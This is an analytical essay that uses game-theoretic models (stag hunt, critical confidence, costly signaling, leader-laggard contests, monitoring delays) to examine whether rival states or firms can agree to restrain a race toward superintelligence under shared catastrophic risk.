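Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited (the cost of CD) drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. He is even more likely to do so if they are starving too. A well-fed hunter can risk waiting for the stag.

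The formula for critical confidence gives the same result. In the running example with a shared risk of 10 percent, a state that restrains alone gets −1, and the critical confidence is 69 percent. If the winner would impose harsher terms, so that this state got −5 instead, fear would rise from 0.9 to 4.9 and the critical confidence to 92 percent, even though the rival's intentions would be no worse.

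States are usually harder to destroy than people, which Jervis considered one of the main reasons why international life is not more violent. But some are more vulnerable than others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with a stable government, could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself before responding. Austria had strong neighbors and feared that foreign revolutions would spread to its territory. It would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor's aims were clear, so it claimed a right to intervene in other states' internal affairs, which made it a threat to them.

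Low vulnerability also lets a state choose after its rival has moved. Suppose a state in the running example can hold back, see that its rival is racing, and then join the race, and that starting late lowers its payoff by 0.2. At a shared risk of 10 percent, its fear is then only 0.2, and the critical confidence falls from 69 to 33 percent. A state with this much time to respond does not need to react to the first ambiguous sign that its rival is cheating.

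When American officials debated a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while advocates thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first. People disagree in a similar way about racing to superintelligence. Someone who expects a sudden leap to a decisive military advantage will think a late start is useless, while someone who expects gradual progress can wait and see.

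How bad CD is also depends on who the rival is. An exploited state could at worst lose its sovereignty, and Jervis thought this less frightening when the two states have similar ideologies or when citizens of the losing state expect to benefit economically. On this account, the United States would need much more confidence to restrain itself against China than against Britain, even if both had identical AI programs.

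For Jervis, the best situation is one in which a state loses little if its rival cheats on an agreement (CD) but loses a great deal in the long run if the agreement collapses (DD). The state's safety doesn't threaten others because it can't use that safety to exploit them. Defensive technology can make a state safe in this way. By contrast, a state that is safe because it is much stronger than its neighbors would suffer little if cooperation broke down, so its neighbors have no leverage over it and will probably arm.

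### What an accident does to both costs

Shared loss-of-control risk makes a mutual race worse for both states, as in Jervis's best case, but it also makes restraint worse for a state whose rival races. The table compares accidents that harm both states with accidents that harm only the state that caused them. Except in the fourth row, it assumes that a shared accident is no more likely when both states race than when one does. The fourth row shows a state that thinks its rival is less careful than itself. CC is 3 throughout.

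| Risk of catastrophe, as one state sees it | DC′ | CD′ | DD′ | Fear | Critical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | None is enough |
| Shared, 10% | 2.6 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 69% |
| Shared, 20% | 1.2 | −2 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 31% |
| Shared, own 10%, rival's 30%, joint race 20% | 2.6 | −3 | −1.2 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 10%, harming only the racer | 2.6 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | Restraint always pays |

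With a shared risk of 10 percent, CD falls by 1 and DD by 1.1, so fear hardly changes. This suggests that Jervis's claim about CD needs qualifying. A starving hunter leaves his post because leaving will feed him. A state exposed to its rival's accidents can't protect itself by racing if the danger is the same whether or not it races, so this part of the harm from CD gives it no reason to race. Only the harm that racing would avert counts toward fear, including subjection to the rival and, in some cases, part of the accident risk.

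If an accident harms only the state that caused it, then at a 10 percent risk each state does best to show restraint whatever its rival does, and the game is harmony. If the rival races, a restrained state still gets 0 and leaves the rival to take the risk alone, while a state that joins the race gets an average of −0.1. This resembles Jervis's best case, since a mutual race now harms both states, while a state that shows restraint alone is not harmed.

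Harmony begins at a risk of 1/11, the same threshold as for shared accidents that happen independently. In both cases a state's own project would add to the danger it faces, so holding back makes the state safer.

Whether an accident harms only the racer probably depends on how powerful the AI is. A faulty system that disrupted its owner's power grid might do little harm elsewhere, but losing control of the kind of system Katzke and Futerman have in mind would endanger everyone. The more powerful the system, the less a state can protect itself by staying out of the race.

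### Trusting one's own safety more than the rival's

Governments may well believe that their own engineers are more careful than their rival's. Suppose a state puts the risk of its own lone project at 10 percent and its rival's at 30 percent. If both race, it thinks that each has an even chance of finishing first and that the first system will decide the outcome, so it puts the joint risk at 20 percent. As the fourth row of the table shows, restraining alone is then worth −3, fear is 1.8, and the state needs to be 82 percent confident that its rival will hold back.

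Fear has doubled because the state now thinks that joining the race lowers the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 20 percent. With a catastrophe worth −10, this adds 1 to fear. A government with this belief could sincerely describe its decision to race as a safety measure.

The rival may put the risk at 10 percent for its own project and 30 percent for the other side's. Then both states need 82 percent confidence that the other will cooperate. They agree that a joint race carries a 20 percent risk and disagree only about whose project is more dangerous. If they agreed on 20 percent for every case, each would need only 31 percent confidence.

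A worse catastrophe does not solve this problem. With a shared risk of 10 percent that both states agree on, raising the cost from 10 to 100 lowers the critical confidence from 69 to 9 percent. With the unequal estimates, it falls only from 82 to 53 percent. As the cost of catastrophe grows, the critical confidence approaches

(rival's risk − joint risk) ÷ (rival's risk − joint risk + own risk)

which here is 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or one half. So a state with these beliefs will always need its rival's restraint to be more likely than not, however terrible the catastrophe.

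The critical confidence is sensitive to how dangerous a contested race is. If the two states would rush each other into mistakes and the joint risk were 30 percent, the critical confidence would be 64 percent. If the joint risk were above about 36 percent, the state would do better to restrain itself even if it were certain that its less careful rival would race.

Helping the rival improve its safety might also reduce fear. Jervis recalled that some American defense analysts of the late 1950s and early 1960s thought it would be good for both sides if the Soviets protected their missiles from attack, since a less vulnerable rival has less reason to strike first. With AI, sharing methods of control could lower the rival's risk in the example from 30 to 10 percent, which would return the critical confidence to 69 percent. But sharing them would also make racing alone safer for the rival, and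 so more attractive. If better methods brought the shared risk below 7 percent, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

### Accepting a 10 percent risk to avoid a 20 percent one

Katzke and Futerman describe a state that risks human extinction even though it cares most about its own survival. In their example, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and believes there is a 10 percent chance that doing so will lead to a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would lead to either loss of control or a decisive Chinese military advantage. The United States considers these equally bad. By its own estimate, building carries a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20 percent chance, so it builds.

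The 20 percent in this example is the probability that China builds superintelligence at all, not the risk of an accident if it does. So the United States is 80 percent confident that China will hold back, and still goes ahead. To see why, let the worst outcome be worth 0 and any other outcome 1. Building is worth 0.9 whatever China intends, because the United States would get there first. Holding back is worth 1 if China also holds back and 0 if it doesn't. Temptation is −0.1 and fear is 0.9, so this is a stag hunt with a critical confidence of

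0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 percent

The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that a threat to all humanity is also a threat to every state's survival, so states concerned with survival should want to eliminate that threat. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show that this doesn't follow. A state may agree that human extinction would end the state too, and still think its rival is the more likely danger.

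The example depends on the assumption that Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction. Suppose a Chinese project would also have a 10 percent chance of loss of control. Holding back would then be the better choice if the United States thought living under Chinese dominance was less than about 44 percent as bad as extinction. Someone who shared Compton's view would compare a 10 percent risk of extinction from building with a 2 percent risk from holding back.

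The example also treats the 20 percent chance that China builds as fixed. China might be less likely to build if it were sure that the United States would not, and if the probability fell below 10 percent, the United States would do better to hold back. Katzke and Futerman suggest that states could make binding commitments to hold back as long as the other side does. This would have the same effect as Jervis's margin of time, since a state bound this way would never hold back alone for long. A public promise would be a weak version of such a commitment, because a government that broke it would lose mainly its credibility.

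### Showing that one can be trusted

The analysis so far has taken a state's confidence in its rival as given. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish three ways in which poor information can lead to conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about what the rival wants or can do. Misperception is an imperfect view of the rival's actions. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about the rival's beliefs, including its beliefs about the state itself. Inspection addresses misperception most directly, while mistrust and misunderstanding can persist even when every data center is visible.

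Governments often fail to notice when they alarm their rivals. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson telling the Senate in 1949 that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. If a government thinks its own peaceful aims are obvious, it will take a rival's precautions as proof of aggression. But Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* shows that even a state without psychological bias can rationally become more fearful when its rival arms, because an expansionist state would be more likely to arm.

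Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) examines how a state can reverse this process with a costly signal, an action that a state with bad intentions would find too risky to imitate. Reassurance works if trustworthy states are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Kydd discusses Mikhail Gorbachev's reassurance strategies at the end of the Cold War as an example.

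The model has two rounds, and the first is a smaller copy of the second. The players are of the two types introduced earlier, benign (with the preferences of a stag hunt) and hostile (with those of a prisoner's dilemma). Yoder and Haynes give them these payoffs:

| | CC | DC | DD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Hostile** | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Each first-round payoff is multiplied by α, the size of that round's stakes relative to the second's. Let *t* be the probability that the other side is benign, and suppose that benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect. Each player's first move then reveals whether it is benign, and two benign players cooperate in the second round.

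For this to be an equilibrium, neither type must gain by acting like the other. A hostile player who pretends to be benign loses α in the first round, whatever the other does. If the other is benign, the pretense earns 2 in the second round. So the hostile player won't pretend if α is at least 2*t*. A benign player who cooperates in the first round gains α if the other is benign and loses α if not, and also gets 2 in the second round if the other is benign. Cooperation is worth the risk if

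*t* × (α + 2) ≥ (1 − *t*) × α

If each side thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, α must be between 0.67 and 2. Below that range, hostile players have so little to lose by cooperating that they can fake it, and above it, even benign players are afraid to cooperate.

Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst of each other, doubt that such conditions ever exist in practice. They argue that states are either so insecure that even benign ones dare not send a signal, or secure enough that hostile ones will send it too. Kydd answers that there is always some intermediate level of stakes at which only benign states will cooperate, however low the initial trust. The inequalities confirm this, but the range becomes very narrow as trust falls. At a *t* of 10 percent, α must be between 0.2 and 0.25, and at 1 percent it must be between 0.02 and about 0.0204.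 Two very suspicious governments would therefore have to judge the value of a first agreement very precisely.

Kydd's result also requires the first round to resemble the second, which may not be true of a race to powerful AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival. This is restraint in using AI rather than in developing it, but they identify two difficulties that affect both. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that an aggressive government could behave well for years, then break its promises once it had a decisive advantage. Suppose a hostile state in Kydd's game could gain 10 instead of 2 by exploiting its rival in the second round, with the first round unchanged. At a *t* of one in three, it would now pretend to be benign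 at any α below 3.3. A benign state won't cooperate at any α above 2, so no first step could distinguish the two.

The other difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem, is that a state's aims can change, as Jervis also recognized. Most signaling models assume that a state's type is fixed, but a government that sincerely wanted only security might become more ambitious once dominance was within reach. Public promises may not help much, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited.

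In a stag hunt, a signal only has to raise the rival's confidence that the other side will cooperate above the critical level, so it does not have to be completely convincing. Patell and Guest note that adversaries may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would get one, in which case modest reassurance might be enough.

A government may offer sincere reassurance and still not show how it judges the risk. In the running example, a government that put the shared risk at 2 percent would count as hostile in Kydd's model even if it wanted only to be safe. To identify benign states, a rival would have to learn what their governments believe about AI as well as what they want.

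### Small doubts about which game it is

In Kydd's model, each side knows its own preferences but is unsure of the other's. In Acharya and Ramsay's *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (2013), two states are unsure of the same fact, the offense-defense balance. If the balance favors offense, both are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it favors defense, both are in a stag hunt. Each state gets a private estimate of the balance that may be slightly wrong.

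A state whose estimate strongly favors offense knows that it is in a prisoner's dilemma and defects. Now consider the estimate least favorable to defense at which any state would still cooperate. A state with this estimate thinks its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be more or less favorable to defense. If it is less favorable, the rival will defect, so the state can be at most 50 percent confident that the rival will cooperate. If the critical confidence needed for cooperation is above 50 percent, the state will defect too, which contradicts the assumption that it would cooperate. The same argument rules out any such threshold, so in the only equilibrium, both states always defect, however accurate their estimates are.

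Acharya and Ramsay's threshold is the same quantity as the critical confidence. They set CD at 0, call the payoff from mutual defection *w*, and call the advantage of mutual cooperation over defecting alone *b*, so the threshold is *w* ÷ (*w* + *b*).

States can therefore defect even when both are certain that they are in a stag hunt, and each is certain that the other is certain. The doubt may arise several steps later, over what one state thinks its rival thinks it thinks. If estimates can be wrong by at most ξ, then in one version of the model each further step raises the estimate a state needs in order to cooperate by ξ × (2*c* − 1), where *c* is the critical confidence. When *c* is 69 percent, each of the infinitely many steps adds about 0.38ξ. When *c* is below one half, the amount is negative and the chain of reasoning no longer rules out cooperation. No government reasons through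 infinitely many steps, and Acharya and Ramsay regard them as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how their rivals see them.

The risk of losing control of AI has a similar structure, since rival governments are trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. In the running example, if the risk is shared and a second racer doesn't increase it, the critical confidence falls to one half at a risk of about 13 percent. Between 7 and 13 percent, both states prefer mutual restraint, but small doubts would undermine it. Above 13 percent, small doubts need not undermine it. If the states held the unequal estimates described above, small doubts would undermine restraint however bad a catastrophe would be, because their critical confidence never falls to one half.

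Talking may not help. Acharya and Ramsay add a stage in which states can send messages that neither bind them nor affect their payoffs, which economists call cheap talk. When only one state can speak and has a limited number of messages, the result doesn't change. A state that intends to defect still wants its rival to cooperate, so it has a reason to send whatever message would bring this about. When both can speak and each has two possible messages, the proof that cooperation still fails requires *b* to be less than a seventh of *w*. At a shared risk of 10 percent in the running example, *b* is 0.4 and *w* is 0.9, so this proof doesn't apply.

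The result holds only under narrow conditions. Some possible estimates must make a state sure that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is better than mutual restraint. If no government could ever believe that, the argument would fail. In Acharya and Ramsay's main examples, the critical confidence must also be above one half. They give a counterexample with a critical confidence of one third, in which states that get sufficiently favorable estimates do cooperate.

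Yoder and Haynes object that the model allows only costless messages, so it doesn't refute Kydd's argument about costly ones. Acharya and Ramsay themselves suspect that costly signals would often work. A government that delayed a large training run would give its rival better evidence than one that announced its good intentions. But the delay would have to show that the government took the danger seriously and expected its rival to do the same, and the rival could mistake it for a technical delay.

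Acharya and Ramsay think their assumptions fit the situation before the First World War, when states were unsure about military technology, but not the situation before the Second, when Germany wanted to overturn the existing order. Mistaking one situation for the other is dangerous. As Jervis recounts, British leaders who believed that needless suspicion had helped cause the first war were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, and the policy they based on this view helped destroy Europe.

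## How a lead and uncertainty change the game

The calculations so far have assumed that both states are equally likely to win, but real rivals are rarely level. A lead can end a stag hunt even if the technology is no more dangerous, because the state that is behind may want to race even when it is sure the leader won't. Roussel and colleagues built their model of a ban on superintelligence around this gap between rivals, and the model is simple enough to work through by hand.

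### A race with a leader and a laggard

Four quantities describe the contest:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. It combines things such as computing power, research progress and national income, and it is 0 when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much more a safe victory is worth than a safe defeat. Victory is worth 1 and defeat 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
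- K is the cost of the catastrophe to each state, as before (the preprint calls it C).
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how much luck affects who wins.

Each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses and wins never causes a catastrophe, while one that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. Racing also makes a state faster, because safety reduces capability in this model. Dropping from full safety to 85 percent adds 0.15 to a state's performance.

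A logistic contest function, an S-shaped curve, turns a lead in performance into a probability:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−lead ÷ σ))

With σ at 0.1, a state level with its rival wins half the time, one with a lead of 0.1 wins 73 percent of the time, and one with a lead of 0.2 wins 88 percent. If one of two level states races while the other pauses, the racer is effectively 0.15 ahead and wins 82 percent of the time.

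If two level states have W at 1, σ at 0.1 and K at 2.5, each gets 0.5 when both pause and 0.05 when both race. A state that races alone wins 82 percent of the time, and its victory is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.475 on average, so it gets 0.39. A state that pauses while its rival races gets −0.12, because it wins only 18 percent of the time and otherwise faces the rival's 15 percent risk. These payoffs have the order of a stag hunt, and the critical confidence is 61 percent.

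### Four thresholds and four worlds

Each state has two thresholds. Let *q* be the chance that its rival wins when both make the same choice, and let B be 0.15 ÷ σ. A state does best to pause against a rival that pauses if

K ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × *q* − 1

and to pause even against a rival that races if

K ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × *q* − 1

Each of the two states has two thresholds, and the position of K among these four determines which of four "worlds" the states are in. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each pauses only if the other does. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

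Level states have the same thresholds, so Subversion can't arise between them. The table gives the ranges of K for each of the other worlds.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race | Trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

A smaller prize lowers both thresholds. So does more luck, because the extra speed from racing then matters less. At a σ of 0.2, a state that races alone wins 68 percent of the time instead of 82 percent. Roussel and colleagues correctly conclude that uncertainty makes more room for a pause, but the stag hunt covers a much narrower range in the third row than in the first, because states reach harmony sooner.

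### What a lead does

A lead lowers *q* for the leader and raises it for the laggard. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the worlds shift as follows.

| Lead | Leader's chance if both make the same choice | Both race | Trust | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
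| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Suppose again that K is 2.5. If neither state leads, they are in a stag hunt. If one leads by 0.1, the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause, because K would have to reach 2.8 for the laggard to pause. The leader would pause if the laggard did, but not if the laggard races, so both race.

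With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it still has a 62 percent chance of winning safely if the laggard races. The laggard does race, because it gets 0.18 by racing and 0.12 if both pause. This cuts the leader's payoff from 0.88 to 0.48. The chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent in a mutual race, but the risk comes from the laggard, which has less to lose.

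In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a mutual race is possible over the widest range of K when the states are level, where it remains an equilibrium up to K = 8.9. It is unavoidable over the widest range when one state is modestly ahead. The value of K below which racing is the only stable outcome rises from 1.6 at parity to about 3.1 at a lead of 0.13, then falls. Past that lead, at which the leader would win 79 percent of the time, there is no stag hunt at any value of K or W. These results complicate their statement that Preemption is dominant near parity, where the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

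A lead can also help. If K is 5, level states are in a stag hunt with a critical confidence of 20 percent, and could still end up racing. If one state leads by 0.1 or more, it pauses whatever the other does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. So a clear leader that fears catastrophe enough can bring about mutual restraint by pausing first, without having to trust its rival.

If K is too low for that, the leader can try to make defeat less painful for the laggard. At a lead of 0.2 and a K of 2.5, the laggard races only if W is above 0.77, so a leader that could credibly promise the loser a quarter of the value of winning would remove the incentive to race. *The IAEA Solution* models a similar bargain, in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When preeminence is very valuable, the size of the gap determines whether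 such a pact can prevent a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that if the rivals are only moderately adversarial, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### A pause that can still win

The word "pause" is misleading in this model. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so even if both pause, one of them builds superintelligence. The preprint's "moratorium" is a slow race in which both sides take every precaution. Similarly, Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula σ affects only which state builds it.

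The results change if a state can't win while it pauses and a mutual pause preserves a status quo worth 0.5 to each side. With W at 1, a lone racer is certain to win and gets 0.85 − 0.15 × K, so temptation is negative once K is above 2.3. But if the states are level, fear stays at 0.425 whatever the value of K, because a second racer doesn't add to the risk of catastrophe. Harmony therefore disappears, and the game remains a stag hunt however high K rises. At a K of 2.5, the critical confidence is 94 percent, compared with 61 percent in the original model. Harmony arises in the original model only because a state that pauses against a racer might still win safely, which cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent.

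A real halt also changes which state is more reluctant. A leader that stops alone gives up a much better chance of victory than a laggard does. With a lead of 0.2 and a K of 5, the leader would need to be 65 percent confident that its rival had stopped before it stopped too, while the laggard would need only 20 percent. This assumes that both value the status quo equally. A leader may well value it more, which would make it less reluctant. Roussel and colleagues' picture of a responsible leader and a reckless laggard therefore fits a contest over safety standards better than a ban.

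The 15 percent figure is also weakly grounded. Roussel and colleagues chose it as a reasonable number in the middle. As support, they cite median forecasts of human extinction of around 5 percent, a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. These forecasts concern AI as a whole, whereas the model's figure should be only the extra risk from racing instead of pausing. If racing gave the same speedup but carried a 5 percent risk, the stag hunt between level states would begin at a K of 6.8 instead of 1.6.

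Finally, the states in this model choose only once, and the contest ends when one of them succeeds. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge both limits and expect that in a longer game a state would pause until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of its rival.

### Returns while waiting

Abraham and colleagues add time to the problem, but treat the two countries as equals. Their one-shot model has a first prize A, a second prize B and a shared cost *c* that both countries pay if either of them accelerates. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x*, below one half, of finishing first. The competitive gain from accelerating is then

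gain = (0.5 − *x*) × (A − B)

Temptation is this gain minus *c*. Fear equals the gain, because both countries bear the shared cost either way. The critical confidence is therefore the gain divided by *c*. If A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 20 percent, the gain is 2.4. A shared cost of 1 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma. A cost of 3 puts them in a stag hunt that requires 80 percent confidence, and a cost of 6 lowers the required confidence to 40 percent.

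In the longer version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and they earn interim returns from ordinary AI. Suppose *c* is 1 and a round's interim return is 1 to each country if both keep to the baseline pace and 0.8 to each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.5. If each country had to commit to one pace until AGI arrived, both would accelerate. But suppose they can watch each other and adopt a "grim trigger", under which both keep to the baseline until either deviates, and then both accelerate for good.

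If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country expects a payoff of 15 from cooperating and about 13.1 from breaking the agreement, so the agreement holds. If the chance is 50 percent, the country expects 7 from cooperating and 7.35 from breaking the agreement, so the agreement fails. The threat of losing future cooperation is weaker when future rounds are less likely. A government that thinks AGI is imminent would therefore be harder to hold to an agreement than one that thinks it is decades away, even if both put the same value on the prize and the risk.

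Distant AGI favors cooperation here only because, until AGI arrives, both countries do worse in a mutual race than under mutual restraint. If faster progress produced better products, so that both countries earned 1.2 a round while accelerating, breaking the agreement would be worth about 16.3 at the 10 percent rate, and cooperation would fail. Fudenberg and Koh make this less hopeful assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where equal progress raises both firms' profits and only the danger of disaster gives them a reason to slow down.

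### A leader that waits

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where one firm is ahead. In their pacing equilibrium, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader chooses its best response, which is often to pause or to advance only as fast as safety research does. Once they are level, both keep pace with safety research.

The leader slows down to let the follower catch up only if it expects the follower to slow down afterward. In one example, the leader starts slightly ahead, exactly at the limit of what safety research can handle, and its rival will race forever. Slowing down until the rival catches up earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, while racing at once earns slightly more, 0.3448, so the leader races. If safety research is far behind, the leader races forever even when the follower would be willing to pace, because waiting for safety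 to catch up would take too long.

In both Fudenberg and Koh's model and Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world, the leader holds back while the laggard races, but the consequences are opposite because the models differ on where the danger comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced system creates risk, so a follower adds none by repeating steps the leader has already taken. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk depends on how careless the winner was, so a hasty laggard is the main threat.

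Each assumption fits some kinds of accident. If AI becomes dangerous at a certain level of capability, a leader can safely let its rival catch up. If a system of any capability is dangerous when its builders skip tests, the leader would do better to share its safety methods before waiting for its rival to catch up.

### Knowing where the rival stands

Governments spend heavily to learn how advanced their rivals' technology is. Researchers who have modeled AI races disagree about whether this knowledge makes a race safer.

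In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) compared three cases. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. The higher μ is, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners on safety. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams that hate each other as much as the model allows, so that each considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

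| μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

The risk is lowest in every case when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, which Armstrong and his co-authors found surprising. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones don't need to, so a disaster requires every team to be weak. When they also know each other's, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and a close contest is dangerous even between two strong teams. When skill matters little and teams are less hostile, full information becomes safer than private information. For example, if a rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own and μ is 1, the risk is 42 percent with full information and 56 percent with private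 information.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this structure, but the best performer is no longer certain to win. It uses the same logistic curve as Roussel and colleagues, with a parameter called decisiveness equal to 1/σ. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and his co-authors.

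Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that full information is less risky than private information except when decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead almost guarantees victory. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close drastically cut safety to win. The second effect is stronger when decisiveness is high. When luck matters more, a narrow lead is worth less, so states that learn they are close cut safety less. The researchers consider complete ignorance unrealistic because states usually have some idea of their own abilities, which leaves a choice between private and public information.

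The Manhattan Project is one of their examples of the harm ignorance can do. The United States put speed ahead of safety partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. Better intelligence might have slowed that race by showing that the rivals were far apart, but accurate intelligence about a close race would have had the opposite effect.

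In both models a disaster is worth 0 (K = 0). At maximum hostility a rival's success is also worth 0, so a laggard has nothing to lose by gambling. Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be worse than defeat even at maximum hostility, but assume that both states know the size of the lead. They conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a pause more stable, which their formulas can test. Suppose one state leads by 0.2, K is 2.5, and each state thinks it equally likely that it is the leader or the laggard. If its rival pauses, a state gets 0.5 from pausing and 0.32 from racing. If its rival races, it gets 0.07 from pausing and 0.05 from racing. Both states therefore pause whatever the other does, whereas with full knowledge the laggard races.

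At a lead of 0.1, states' ignorance of their positions turns an unavoidable race into a stag hunt with a critical confidence of 46 percent. The conjecture holds in these cases because a state that doesn't know it is losing has no reason to be desperate. It fails when K is 5 and the lead is 0.1. States that know their positions are then certain to pause, because the leader has so little need to race, while states that don't know are in a stag hunt with a critical confidence of only 6 percent.

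Emery-Xu and his co-authors also find that, whatever states know about each other, the race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser's precautions affect the risk, relative to the winner's. Safety is then a public good, and each state has an incentive to let the other provide it.

### Seeing a rival slow down

Information about a rival's behavior is more likely to be useful than information about its strength. In a stag hunt, a state needs to know whether the other side is holding back, which is the kind of knowledge Fudenberg and Koh study.

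*Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers what happens if a firm can develop a model internally for a while before its rival sees it. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace gains a lead during this delay, and keeps it after the rival finds out and starts racing too. If the risk of disaster is low, pacing cannot be sustained however short the delay is, and if the risk is high, pacing can survive any delay. At intermediate risk, pacing can survive only delays up to a maximum length. With the growth and discount rates from one of the paper's examples and a constant hazard whenever capabilities exceed safety, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes this maximum about seven times longer. States that disagree about the danger will therefore also disagree about how promptly they need to see each other's work. Even with a very short delay, mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

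The need for prompt information is clearest when stopping is permanent. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. It mentions a January 2026 discussion at the World Economic Forum, where someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

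If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the proportional gain in profit from further progress no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue, so the firms don't need a treaty. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, this reasoning fails, and there are equilibria in which both race until disaster strikes.

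If each firm strongly suspects that its rival would never stop under any circumstances, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when each would quickly learn that the other had stopped. When the suspicion is weak, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In between, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and better monitoring can make matters worse before it makes them better. Each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Faster detection reduces the harm from waiting, so two firms that would have stopped unconditionally under slow monitoring may now keep racing while each waits for the other. If detection becomes fast enough, stopping first is worthwhile again because the rival follows almost at once.

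## Defensive AI and the offense-defense balance

Faster detection lets a state learn sooner whether its rival has stopped racing, and better defenses reduce its losses if the rival hasn't. Defenses also reduce what a racing state can win from one that holds back, so they raise the CD payoff and lower the DC payoff. AI could improve defenses, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws, but it could also help attackers.

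### What offense costs to offset, and whether striking first pays

Jervis split the offense-defense balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to attack or to wait and defend.

Arms races depend most on how much a state must spend to offset a rival's spending. Suppose 50 cents of new forces is enough to offset a dollar of the rival's. One state adds a dollar, the rival replies with 50 cents, the first state answers with 25 cents, and together they end up spending about two dollars. If offsetting a dollar took $1.50, the replies would grow to $1.50, $2.25, $3.38 and so on without limit. In an AI race, cheap defense would let a state that had held back blunt a racing rival's advantage.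 This would raise the state's payoff for holding back alone (CD) and lower the rival's payoff for racing alone (DC).

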